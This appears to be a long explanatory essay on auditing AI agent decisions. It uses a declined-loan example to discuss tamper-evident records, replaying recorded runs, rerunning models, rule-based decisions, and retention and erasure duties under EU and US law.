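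Their proposal is for each party to record its own part and attach a shared identifier, so that an auditor can put the pieces together. There would be four types of record:

| Type of record | What it covers in the flight example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Her agent authorises the booking agency's agent to find one |
| Authorisation change | She raises the spending limit, or her permission expires |
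| Action | The airline's system issues the ticket |

An independent service would sign the records and register important ones with a transparency log, if possible before they leave the system where the events took place. A record could also include an attestation, a signed statement about what software was running and how it was configured. The attestation helps an auditor decide whether a record is authentic, while the transparency log shows that the record existed at the time claimed. If the parties prefer not to use an outside store, each agent could keep its own and send copies of its records to the agents it deals with. The auditor would then have to put more trust in the companies that run those agents.

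Prompts and tool responses often contain private information, and a transparency log may have many readers. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want to let operators register a hash and keep the content elsewhere. The content could then disappear before the hash does, and they leave the rules on retention for later guidance. Registering a hash also still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

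The proposal is still an individual Internet-Draft, like Sharif's log format, and has no standing as a standard. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027 and describes its example records as placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind also asked the Internet Engineering Task Force for a meeting aimed at forming a working group, but it declined in July.

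### Saying why something is missing

Any record will have gaps, and the officer needs to know why each one is there. If the entry for the employer's web page is blank, the page may have failed to load, a contract may have prevented the lender from keeping it, or someone may have removed it from the officer's copy to protect another person's privacy.

Kühlewind and Birkholz make a limited recommendation about this. If an attestation is unavailable, they regard its absence as a fact relevant to the audit, which the record can include. The lender could apply the same principle to all its evidence, and in particular separate material that it is withholding from material that it never captured:

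| Status in the record | What the officer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Stored | She can read and check the copy |
| Withheld | A copy exists, and she can ask for access or challenge the reason |
| Deleted | The lender had a copy until the date given |
| Received but not copied | The agent obtained the material, but the lender has no copy |
| Request failed | The agent didn't obtain the material, although the failure may have affected the decision |
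| Not requested | The agent never asked for it |

Each status needs a reason, such as the contract clause that prohibits storage. The program should write the first status on day 0 and add a new entry if the status changes. Otherwise, a lender that wanted to hide an embarrassing web page in month 18 could claim it had never captured the page. With a witnessed chain, the day 0 entry would contradict that claim.

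### An intact record can still be false

The strongest objection to this approach is that an intact store proves only that nobody changed the entries after the program wrote them, not that the entries were true or that nothing was missing. A lender could spend a lot of money protecting a misleading record, and an official-looking check mark beside each hash might make people trust it more than they should.

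The objection is correct about what hashes prove. Negi and Beshane describe an intact log with a gap. In their test on eleven invented screen-sharing scenes, the system logged 23 events but not its ten writes to the assistant's memory, because the log has no entry type for them. An auditor could confirm every hash in that log without learning about the memory writes.

A record can also be false by accident. If the lender's program logs a default score as though the bureau had sent it, the chain will preserve that error for as long as the lender keeps the log. This is a good reason to capture important responses in two places.

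But an intact record is still harder to falsify selectively than an ordinary one, because the lender has to commit to it before it knows who will complain. Suppose one declined applicant in 200 appeals. Without a protected store, the lender can wait for the appeal and alter one file, but with a witnessed chain it would have to prepare about 200 false records on day 0 for every one it needed, and keep them all consistent with other evidence. The chain does little against a lender that falsifies every record in the same way.

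Some of that other evidence comes from outside the lender. If the bureau added a digital signature to each response, the lender could not invent a score of 612. The usual encryption of web traffic protects the response in transit but gives the lender nothing it can later show an outsider to prove what the bureau sent.

An auditor can check for missing records by comparing counts. If the loan system lists 100,000 decisions and the store contains 99,988 decision records, 12 are missing. The bureau's invoices show how many credit files the lender requested, and the model provider's bills show how many tokens it used. The auditor can't tell from these numbers what a missing record contained, but the lender would have trouble changing all of them.

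A regulator could also submit test applications and later ask for their records. If the lender had failed to keep a share p of its records at random, the chance of finding all n test records would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of records were missing, all 60 tests would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the regulator would probably notice. With 1% missing, they would all succeed about 55% of the time. The method assumes the gaps are random. A lender that deleted only its most embarrassing decisions would pass, unless one of the test applications had led to such a decision.

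All these checks need at least one honest party with its own record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. If the lender, its storage company and its witness agreed to replace the record of day 0, the officer would have to look for evidence that none of them controlled, such as the bureau's own file or the letter the applicant has.

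## What an auditor can learn by replaying a captured decision

Suppose the lender's record of the declined loan is intact and unfalsified. The appeals officer can read it, and for many appeals that is enough. To check whether the lender's program handled the material correctly, she can replay the run using the recorded responses instead of live ones. To find out how often the model would decline this application, or what it would do under a different policy, she has to call the model again, if it still exists.

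### Rebuilding a run from its log

Most agent programs write a log alongside their work. ActiveGraph, the open-source system described in *The Log is the Agent*, instead computes the agent's whole state from the log, much as a bank could work out a balance by adding up every transaction. An ActiveGraph program consists of small pieces of code called behaviours. Each behaviour waits for a certain kind of change, reacts to it and logs the result as new events, which may trigger other behaviours. If the lender had built its agent this way, the run might have gone as follows:

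1. The application arrives, and the program logs it.
2. A behaviour requests the applicant's credit file. The program logs the request and the bureau's response of 612.
3. The response triggers another behaviour, which sends the instructions, policy passages and score to the model. The program logs the request and the model's response.
4. The model's response triggers a behaviour that logs the decline.

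Each event includes the time, the behaviour that produced it and the event that triggered it, so the officer can trace the decline back to the model's response, the request behind it, and the score. Software can also rebuild the state at any moment by applying the events up to that point in order.

In a strict replay, ActiveGraph runs the behaviours again, supplies the recorded response when a behaviour requests the credit file, and stops at the first event that differs from the record.

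This works only if the program's code doesn't read the clock, draw its own random numbers or contact outside services except through ActiveGraph, which records what comes back. Suppose a behaviour calculated the applicant's age from the computer's clock. She was 34 on day 0 and is 35 in month 18, so a strict replay would stop at the first event that contains her age. ActiveGraph doesn't check for such mistakes in advance, and a test replay on day 0 would have missed this one because her age had not yet changed.

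The paper's demonstration researches three sample companies and writes an investment memo on each. It produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave byte-for-byte identical logs. But all the model and tool responses came from stored samples, so the demonstration shows that the bookkeeping works but doesn't show that a live model would give the same responses each time.

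### Why a replay almost always matches

A lender can also record an existing agent from the outside. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which passes an agent's network traffic through a proxy and saves it. During a replay, agrepl blocks all network access and answers the agent's requests from the recording. In 250 replays of five workloads, it had a perfect fidelity score of 1.0. The typical step took 98.3% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for outside services.

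A perfect score is close to guaranteed when the answers come from the recording. Let x be the starting input, a₁, a₂ and so on the recorded answers, and g the agent program without its model. Each request then depends only on the input and the answers so far:

q_{i+1} = g(x, a₁, …, a_i).

The first request depends only on x, so it is the same as on day 0. The recording supplies a₁, so the second request is also the same, and so on to the end. This argument doesn't involve the model, so the replay would reproduce the original answers perfectly even if they had been random words.

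The 250 replays are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only five workloads, with an average of 50 replays each, and repeating a deterministic replay adds little. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) report that their own replay software similarly showed no differences over 20 repetitions of six recorded failures. They acknowledge that this determinism is "partly by construction", because simple simulated functions stood in for the models.

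A replay tests the recording and the program, and either can fail. *Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what a program depends on into three classes. In the loan case, the debt ratio calculation is deterministic, so software can repeat it. The policy passages can change, but the software can use a saved copy. A replay can't include the bureau's response if nobody saved it.

A mismatch can also expose tampering. Suppose an employee changes the score in the stored bureau response from 612 to 580 but forgets to change it in the stored request to the model. In a replay, the program builds a request containing 580, which doesn't match the recorded one. *reproducible agent trajectory* makes a related argument that if an auditor can repeat a programming agent's recorded actions and get exactly the code it delivered, she has a way to detect a history that someone invented afterwards.

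But a match shows only that the parts of the record are consistent with each other. If the employee had changed the score in both places and rewritten the model's response to match, the replay would still succeed. *Proof of Execution* likewise claims only that replay shows internal consistency under the recorded conditions.

Engineers can pause a replay and inspect the program, so they can learn more from it than a pass or a fail. They might see a timeout from the bureau go into one function and a default score come out. The log may record both the timeout and the score, but the replay shows which line of code turned the timeout into that score.

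### Finding the right recorded answer

During a replay, the software must match each request to its recorded answer. This is difficult when identical requests received different answers. Suppose a trading agent checks a share price before and after calculating an order, and receives $50.10 and then $50.40. Both requests have the same tool name and arguments, so a record keyed only on those two fields doesn't distinguish them.

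ActiveGraph looks up tool responses by this kind of key, and the paper doesn't explain how it would tell the two prices apart. If ActiveGraph returned $50.40 both times, a strict replay would probably stop at the first price and report a difference, even though the program had run correctly.

The loan agent could have the same problem. If its first request to the bureau timed out and an identical second request returned 612, a replay that supplied 612 both times would hide the timeout from the officer.

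Chronicle instead numbers the calls to each tool, so the first price request gets the first recorded price and the second gets the second. If the program makes more or fewer calls to a tool than it did originally, the replay raises an error. However, this check only counts calls, so it can miss a change in their order. If a changed program requests two applicants' scores in the opposite order, each applicant could receive the other's score. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this limitation and suggest a hash that also covers the order.

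Another solution is to check both the order and the content. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method for debugging groups of agents. The method returns a recorded result only if the request's position and standardised content both match the recording. This would distinguish the two prices and detect the swapped applicants. agrepl computes a key from each request, so it can distinguish the prices only if the key includes the request's position.

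Exact matching can also be too strict. Docker's recorder for its cagent program ignores the random identifiers that OpenAI attaches to tool calls because, according to Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*, they would otherwise break the replay. *reproducible agent trajectory*, however, requires byte-for-byte equality. An auditor should be able to see every field that the software ignores, since ignoring an account number would be much more serious than ignoring a random identifier.

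The roadmap in Taiwrash's *agrepl* repository includes approximate matching, possibly using AI. This might be convenient for a programmer who has reworded a prompt, but in an audit it could return an answer that was recorded for a different question.

A changed program may also ask something that isn't in the record at all. Suppose the lender fixes its agent to request proof of a guarantor, which the original agent never did:

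| System | What happens when the program asks something new |
|---|---|
| ActiveGraph, strict mode | The replay stops at the difference |
| ActiveGraph, permissive mode | The program makes a live call and logs the new answer |
| Chronicle | The replay raises an error if it should have answered from the record; a call that the developers did not mark for recording goes out live |
| agrepl | The program gets no live answer, because the network is blocked |

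In the financial-agent experiments discussed earlier, Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of answers is not enough when an agent can make different requests, and recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests that have no match. For an audit, stopping the replay is usually safest, because a live call in month 18 would mix new facts with old ones and the officer might not notice.

### Branching a run to test a change

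A *branch*, or fork, keeps a recorded run up to a chosen event and continues differently from there. In ActiveGraph's example, someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run. The software takes the first 149 steps from the record, so only the later steps need new model calls. It can also list the differences between the two runs. Everything after the branch point is a rerun, because the software calls the model and the services live.

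Developers can use branching to test a repair. In one of Chronicle's six failures, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 of shares read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developers add a check that blocks such a large sale. Replaying the whole run from the record would not test the check, because the trading tool would just return its recorded result. Chronicle therefore lets the developers reuse the model's recorded first response while actually running the repaired tool. In this test, the tool receives the same mistaken order and blocks it.

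Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another, to see what such tests would miss. Their tests detected 51. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference with the recorded input, and 31 affected only details the tests ignored. Tests that took every answer from the record detected none of the 192.

The 110 undetected changes show how little one case can reveal about others. If the lender repairs its agent and the applicant's case now comes out correctly, the officer still doesn't know whether the repair works for other applicants. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce a recorded error, so the lender couldn't use it to check how a repaired program handles the bureau's original timeout, which is the kind of fault the lender would want to test.

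When a branch calls the model again, the result may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which branches failed runs to look for their causes, reports how often the model repeats its recorded action instead of assuming it will. The repeats were exact with a local model that handled one request at a time and used a fixed seed, but the officer would need many runs with a hosted model.

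### Running the model 200 times

If the model is still in service, the officer can send it the captured input many times and count how often it reaches each decision. She should start just after the last tool response, so that the model doesn't need to make new tool calls. She should also leave out the recorded reasoning, because including the argument for declining the loan will probably lead the model to the same answer.

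As an illustration, suppose 124 of 200 reruns end in a decline. That is 62%, and the usual 95% interval is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.62 ± 0.07,

or about 55% to 69%. The applicant has learned something important, since the model might well have approved her loan with exactly the same information. She could reasonably ask for a person to review the application, even if nobody can explain the original decline.

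A very different count might make the officer doubt the record. If none of the 200 reruns ended in a decline, the chance of a decline on this input would probably be below about 1.5%. The decision on day 0 could have been a rare outcome. The provider could also have changed the model, someone could have altered the record, or the original model could have had access to hidden text, as in Zhang and Yang's experiment with rejected steps.

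The officer can also test the effect of a document by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose she replaces the passages from version 7 of the policy with the corresponding ones from version 9, and 82 of 200 reruns end in a decline. That is 41%, which is 21 percentage points lower than with version 7, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 31 points. She then has good evidence that version 9 makes a decline less likely for this application and this model.

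She should first compare two sets of reruns that both use version 7. With 200 reruns in each set and a true rate of 62%, the two observed rates could easily differ by nine points by chance. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets a similar rule for services whose computations vary with load. Under that rule, researchers should measure how much the results differ when nothing has changed, and not report any effect smaller than that difference.

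Even a clear effect doesn't show why the original run ended in a decline. Suppose that, of 100 possible runs, each with its own random draws, 62 end in a decline under version 7 and 41 under version 9. At least 21 of the 62 declines must then become approvals under version 9, and as many as 59 could if all 38 other runs change from approval to decline. So the chance that this particular decline would have become an approval is between 34% and 95%. More reruns would give more precise values for the two rates, but wouldn't show where in that range the chance lies.

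### When the same decision hides different runs

A count of declines also leaves out how the model reached them. Khatchadourian's framework, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), therefore compares repeated runs at several levels of detail. In the results given earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions far more often than its sequence of tools. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern on compliance alerts, using the same sequence of tools in all eight runs on 46 of 50 cases but reaching the same decision in all eight on only 43.

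The number of runs affects these percentages. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but eight runs only about 43%. The local models had eight runs per case and the hosted models had three, so their scores are not directly comparable.

In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian tested newer models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times, and 570 of the 600 runs belonged to groups complete enough to analyse. The table shows the average share of runs that agreed with the most common result for their case:

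| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The last row shows even less agreement than it seems to. With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, because the most common result always includes at least one run. A score of 45% means that all three runs gave different results in at least about two-thirds of cases. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so changes in outside data can't explain the differences.

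Some of these differences are trivial, such as a reworded reason for escalating a case. Others affect what information the model had. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions and tool names would have concluded that the runs were identical.

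Missing records can also make runs look alike. In September 2026, Khatchadourian ran two small local models 48 times on simple accounting cases, then deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from copies of the logs. The edited logs still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools flagged only the 24 runs whose task required them. A comparison with a second record, which the software had made as each tool finished, flagged all 48.

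In the original DFAH records, when the decision varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty. These are the cases in which a reader would most want to know what the tools had returned to the model.

### Decisions that a rule made

An auditor is in a much better position if a fixed rule, rather than a language model, made the final choice. *Brain API* uses rules to choose how to carry out a request. In its main example, a compliance officer asks for a report on a dataset, and the options include a service hosted in the United States, a cheaper cloud model and a job on the company's own machines. The system removes options that break rules, such as limits on where data may go, then selects one of the rest.

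The decision record contains the request, the policy versions, the relevant conditions and the options the system considered. An auditor can apply the same rules to the same options and get the same choice, without contacting a model or an outside service. In the prototype's evaluation, the record alone was enough to re-derive every decision.

The loan could work this way too. If ordinary code declines any application with debts above 40% of income, the officer can replay the decision with only the rule, the monthly debts of $1,260 and the monthly income of $3,000. She gets 42% and a decline every time. She also knows why the program declined the loan, because all it did was compare that percentage with the limit.

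The officer can test version 9 just as precisely. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that approves or blocks agents' actions and lets an auditor apply a new policy to old requests without running the agent again. If version 9 sets the limit at 45%, the applicant passes. She needs one calculation to find this out, instead of the 400 model calls in the earlier illustration.

But a decision can be easy to re-derive and still be wrong. While testing *Brain API* on rules written for another system, its developer discovered that the prototype allowed anything that no rule prohibited, which would have reversed the outcome of every access policy. An auditor who re-derived those decisions with the same software would have got the same wrong answers. Re-deriving a decision confirms that the program followed its rule, so someone must still check the rule.

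Many policies are also hard to write in this form. The prototype's first rule language could express only 3 of 49 real policies from a widely used library. An improved version could express 28, and it matched the library's published answers in all 42 test cases that the developer could encode. It would be even harder to write a rule for whether a web page casts doubt on an applicant's job. A lender could have the model extract figures from documents and use ordinary code for the final comparison. The officer could then reproduce the comparison exactly, but she would still have to check the extracted figures against the stored documents.

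### When the old program no longer runs

A replay needs the lender's agent program as well as its records, and old software often stops working. A library it depends on may have been withdrawn or changed in an incompatible way. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) tried to run existing checks from machine-learning research projects in 39 cases, each pairing a fixed version of a project with one planned change to it. Only 13 cases produced a result at first, and 24 did after a limited effort to repair the others.

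A lender's program might last longer than research code, which often has no one to maintain it. But even if an old program still starts, it may no longer behave as it did on day 0. Shulepov's planned changes included a different random seed, looser requirements for library versions and a different way of dividing the data. The projects' own checks detected only two of the 23 changes that made a real difference. These checks were not designed to find such changes, but the result shows that a program can pass its tests after something important has changed.

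A strict replay is a better check for this purpose because it compares every recorded event. The lender could save the program with its libraries and operating system, then replay a few old decisions every few months. If an update broke the replay, the staff could repair it before an applicant appealed.

The lender should also store the evidence in formats that other software can open. If the old program fails in month 18, the officer can still read the policy passages, the bureau's response and the model's output, even though she can't replay the run.

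## How long records must be kept, and when they must be deleted

The appeals officer can read or replay the record in month 18 only if the lender still has it. Record-keeping rules set minimum retention periods, but privacy law requires a company to delete personal information that it no longer needs. Legislators wrote many of these rules before AI agents existed, so it is often unclear how they apply to search results or a model's reasoning.

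### Events or evidence?

Suppose the lender also serves customers in the EU. The EU AI Act classifies judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and it places its strictest duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the official text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The system must have this ability for as long as it is in use, but this doesn't mean that anyone must keep each log for that long.

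The recorded events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping its provider monitor it after release, and helping the company that uses it monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention retrieved passages, tool responses or reasoning.

The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. For these systems, the logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the people who verified the result. They must also include input data, but only the data that led to a match. The Act does not list required log contents in this way for credit decisions.

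A lender could plausibly argue that the following log satisfies Article 12:

- 09:14:02, policy search completed, five passages returned
- 09:14:05, credit-file request succeeded
- 09:14:31, application declined

The officer couldn't learn from this log that the score was 612 or which version of the policy the agent had read. A regulator might answer that outdated policies are a known risk, which nobody can identify from a log that omits the version. That reading of the first purpose is reasonable, but it would require keeping only a version number, not the passage itself. Deriving a duty to keep the reasoning would be even harder.

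### At least six months, from December 2027

Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system's provider to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum. A lender that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer.

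If the lender kept its logs for only six months, it would have deleted them a year before the applicant appealed. She could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for loans, because applicants often challenge decisions later than that. But the Act doesn't specify a longer period, so the lender would have to choose one and defend it.

Both articles also apply only to logs under the party's control, so they don't give the lender access to reasoning that a model provider keeps on its own servers. Article 26, as reproduced by the compliance-software company Cyberday, also says that banks and similar institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial-services law already requires. A bank's retention period may therefore depend on that law.

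These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

Most systems already in use on the start date are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that launched its agent in 2026 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. The model's provider will probably retire it in that time, and it is unclear whether replacing it would count as a significant design change.

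### The logging standards are unfinished

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, regulators presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation, one European and one international.

CEN, the European standards body, opened its draft standard, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May 2026 and forecasts publication in May 2027 (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, but that neither document was finished. In July, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management.

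The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account" of how a system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not cover the needs of an applicant who wants to know why she was declined, and a log could meet it without showing what the agent read about her.

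The draft's retention rule may help the applicant more. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the company must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so a discriminatory decline could qualify. The lender might argue that the harm is reversible because it can still approve the loan on appeal, though the applicant could respond that she lost the house she wanted to buy.

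ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, comes closer to covering evidence. It says logs "can include" input data, outputs and decisions, and it lists the acquisition of external data as a possible source of log entries. This wording doesn't require companies to log any of these, because standards use "shall" for requirements. The draft does require companies to consider risk when they decide which events to log, and it allows them to limit what the logs contain to protect privacy.

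*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the same draft as requiring logs to cover failed operations, retries and fallback mechanisms. If the credit bureau timed out and the program filled in a default score, an officer should be able to find both events in the log. But if the agent retrieved version 6 of the policy instead of version 7, the software had no error to report, so a log that meets the standard could omit this fault.

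### Would other rules have preserved the loan file?

Rules for particular industries are often older than the AI Act and often require records to be kept longer. They also tend to cover the records of a transaction rather than the events in a computer system, and transaction records are closer to the evidence an officer needs.

| Rule | Minimum period | What would remain in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
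| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Six months | Possibly nothing |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | 25 months after notice of the outcome | The application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice |
| US Regulation B, credit to small businesses | 12 months after notice of the outcome | Possibly nothing |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers | Three or six years for most records | The records that the rule lists, such as orders and business communications |
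| Canada's Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | No fixed period for individual decisions | Documentation of the model, but not necessarily of the decision |
| US Medicare rules for hospitals | Five years | The patient's medical record |

In the United States, only Regulation B would apply to the declined loan. It probably requires the lender to keep the bureau's response, because the lender used that response to evaluate the application. An official comment on computerised decisions gives some support for requiring the lender to keep the web page too. The comment allows a lender whose system decides mechanically to keep only the information entered into the system, rather than the whole written application. By the same logic, text that the program placed in the model's input was "entered", wherever it came from. But the comment concerns simpler scoring systems, and a lender could argue that it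 doesn't extend to an agent that finds its own material. The comment fits the model's reasoning even less well, because the model generated it.

The 25-month minimum is also shorter than the time an applicant has to sue for credit discrimination, which is generally five years under US law. A lender could lawfully discard the file almost three years before that deadline, and would then have little evidence to defend itself. This is a practical reason to keep records beyond the minimum.

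Rule 17a-4 is stricter about how a firm stores its records. Until 2023, broker-dealers that kept electronic records had to use write-once storage. They can now use an audit trail instead, which must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original. Such an audit trail resembles a hash chain with copies of earlier versions. However, the rule covers only a set list of records, which includes an order to sell shares but not the search results that led an agent to place the order, unless they count as part of a business communication.

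In its guideline for banks and insurers, Canada's federal financial regulator expects them to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and to document how they develop, approve and monitor them. An auditor could use these records to learn which model a bank was running on day 0 and what limitations the bank knew about. But the guideline is about managing models, so the bank could have excellent documentation and no copy of the applicant's score.

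The hospital rule has a similar gap. Suppose an agent recommends that a patient go home after reading her blood tests and a passage from a treatment guideline. The blood tests belong in her medical record, which must contain information that supports the diagnosis, but the passage probably doesn't belong there. The six-year period in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers a hospital's privacy and security documentation rather than patients' charts, though people sometimes cite it for charts.

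A company can also have a retention rule without following it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems. A lender might have a 25-month rule for loan files, while a debugging system that the records department doesn't know about deletes the AI agent's tool responses after 30 days.

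### What the applicant can demand under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people access to their personal data. If a company makes an important decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, resisted giving details, citing trade secrecy.

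The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so a company can't just hand over a complicated formula or describe every step of the computation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

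Trade secrecy doesn't automatically justify refusing the request either. If the lender believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the requester may see. This is easier if the lender keeps the full evidence and removes confidential parts only from the copies it discloses, because it couldn't hand over parts it had deleted on day 0.

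It is less clear whether the applicant could obtain the model's reasoning as part of her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's personal data. In *YS* (2014), it held that an immigration official's legal analysis was not personal data, although facts in it about the immigration applicant were. A passage that casts doubt on the security of the applicant's job resembles the examiner's comments, while one about how to interpret the guarantor exception is closer to the legal analysis.

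### Can the lender explain the decision without the record?

If ordinary code had compared the applicant's debts with the limit, the lender could explain the decline using only the rule and her figures. It could tell her that she would have passed with monthly debts of $1,200 or less, and it could delete everything else without weakening that explanation.

If a language model made the decision, the lender can't calculate a threshold this way. It would have to rerun the model with changed inputs, but by month 18 the model has been retired. The lender could still describe how its agent usually handles applications, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires it to explain the principles it actually applied to this applicant's data. Without the record, it couldn't show that the general description fits her case.

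The lender could run these variations on day 0 and save the results. Testing five changes 20 times each would take 100 model calls, which might be reasonable for declined loans but not for every routine decision. As in the earlier illustration with 200 reruns, the results would describe the model's tendencies, not the cause of one decline. They would still be better than an explanation written 18 months later from the application and the message.

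The judgment doesn't say how long a company must keep the material for an explanation. An older case, *Rijkeboer* (2009), may offer guidance. The city of Rotterdam kept residents' personal data for a long time but deleted the records of who had received the data after a year. The Court held that keeping the two for such different periods did not fairly balance the resident's right of access against the city's burden, unless keeping the records longer would have been excessively burdensome.

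By analogy, a lender that keeps a decline on file for five years but deletes the evidence behind it after six months might have trouble justifying the difference. The analogy is imperfect because the case concerned recipients of data under the law that preceded the GDPR. But its reasoning would count against a lender that deleted the evidence early merely to avoid questions.

### Why not keep everything?

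The GDPR also limits how long the lender may keep the evidence. Under the principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing requires. The Digital Omnibus doesn't alter this. The European Parliament and Council state that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few specific provisions. The lender therefore can't justify a permanent archive by saying that an auditor might want it someday.

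A person can also ask a company to erase her data, but the company may keep what it needs to meet a legal duty under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the applicant requested erasure in month 6, the lender could probably keep the score and the policy passages until her deadline to sue had passed. It would need a separate reason to keep a page listing the names of her colleagues, and that reason would be weak if the page had played no part in the decision.

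She may instead want the lender to keep evidence that it plans to delete. Under the GDPR, if the lender no longer needs her data but she needs them for a legal claim, she can require the lender to restrict their use rather than erase them. This right is of little use unless she knows that the evidence exists and when it will be deleted, so the lender should include the deletion date when it tells her about the decline.

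Keeping everything also creates a security problem. A loan decision record combines and labels data that was previously held separately, such as the credit file at the bureau and the employment details at the employer. It also adds a model's speculation about the applicant. The evidence for 100,000 loans would fit on a memory stick, so one dishonest employee could take all of it. The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exposed data on about 147 million people. A breach of decision records would also expose the model's speculation about each applicant.

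Write-once storage makes some mistakes harder to correct. If the agent fetched another customer's medical letter by accident and the program saved it, the lender couldn't remove the letter until the storage lock expired. The lender needs a way to make personal material unreadable before then.

### Deleting the key

One way is to encrypt each item with its own key:

1. The program generates a random key k for the item x.
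2. It encrypts the item, which gives c = E(k, x).
3. It writes c to the append-only store and H(c), its hash, to the log.
4. It saves k in a separate store that permits deletion.

When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the encryption key k. Nobody can read the item any more, but the hash chain still verifies because it covers the ciphertext c, which hasn't changed. The log shouldn't also contain an unsalted hash of the plaintext x, since someone might be able to recover a short value, such as a credit score, by hashing guesses until one matches.

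This method destroys the item's entire content. The officer could still learn its approximate size and when the program stored it, but not whether the score was 612 or 580. The lender needs a separate key for each item if it wants to delete the web page and keep the score, because destroying a single key for the whole application would delete both.

Deletion also fails if copies of the key or the item survive. If the lender backs up its keys every night and keeps each backup for 90 days, anyone with access to the backups can still read the item for up to 90 days after the key is deleted. The program must also remove any unencrypted copies from debugging logs and caches.

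Data-protection authorities have been cautious about treating key deletion as full erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, whose entries are also permanent, the French authority CNIL accepted that making data practically inaccessible has nearly the same effect as erasing it. But encrypted data can still be personal data, and someone might later break the encryption. A lender that can also delete the encrypted copy should do so when the lock expires.

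A manager who wanted to hide an embarrassing decision could also delete the 32-byte key, making the encrypted record unreadable even though it remains in write-once storage. The key store therefore needs its own protection, such as a minimum period before deletion and approval by two people.

### Leaving a marker

When the lender deletes an item, the log entry that records its new status serves as a marker. The marker should give the date, the reason, and the person or rule responsible. The original entry and its hash stay in the chain, but the officer can't recover the item's contents from them.

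The deletion date can itself be important evidence. If the lender deleted the web page in month 12 under a rule that applied to every application, she has little reason to be suspicious. If it deleted the page two days after receiving the appeal, she should ask why. To compare the date with the rule, she also needs the retention schedule in force on day 0, so the lender should keep old versions of it.

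A marker can also reveal private information. One that reads "Psychiatric report deleted at the applicant's request" would defeat the purpose of the deletion. A neutral label and a code for the reason are usually enough, and the lender should eventually delete the link between the marker and the applicant's name.

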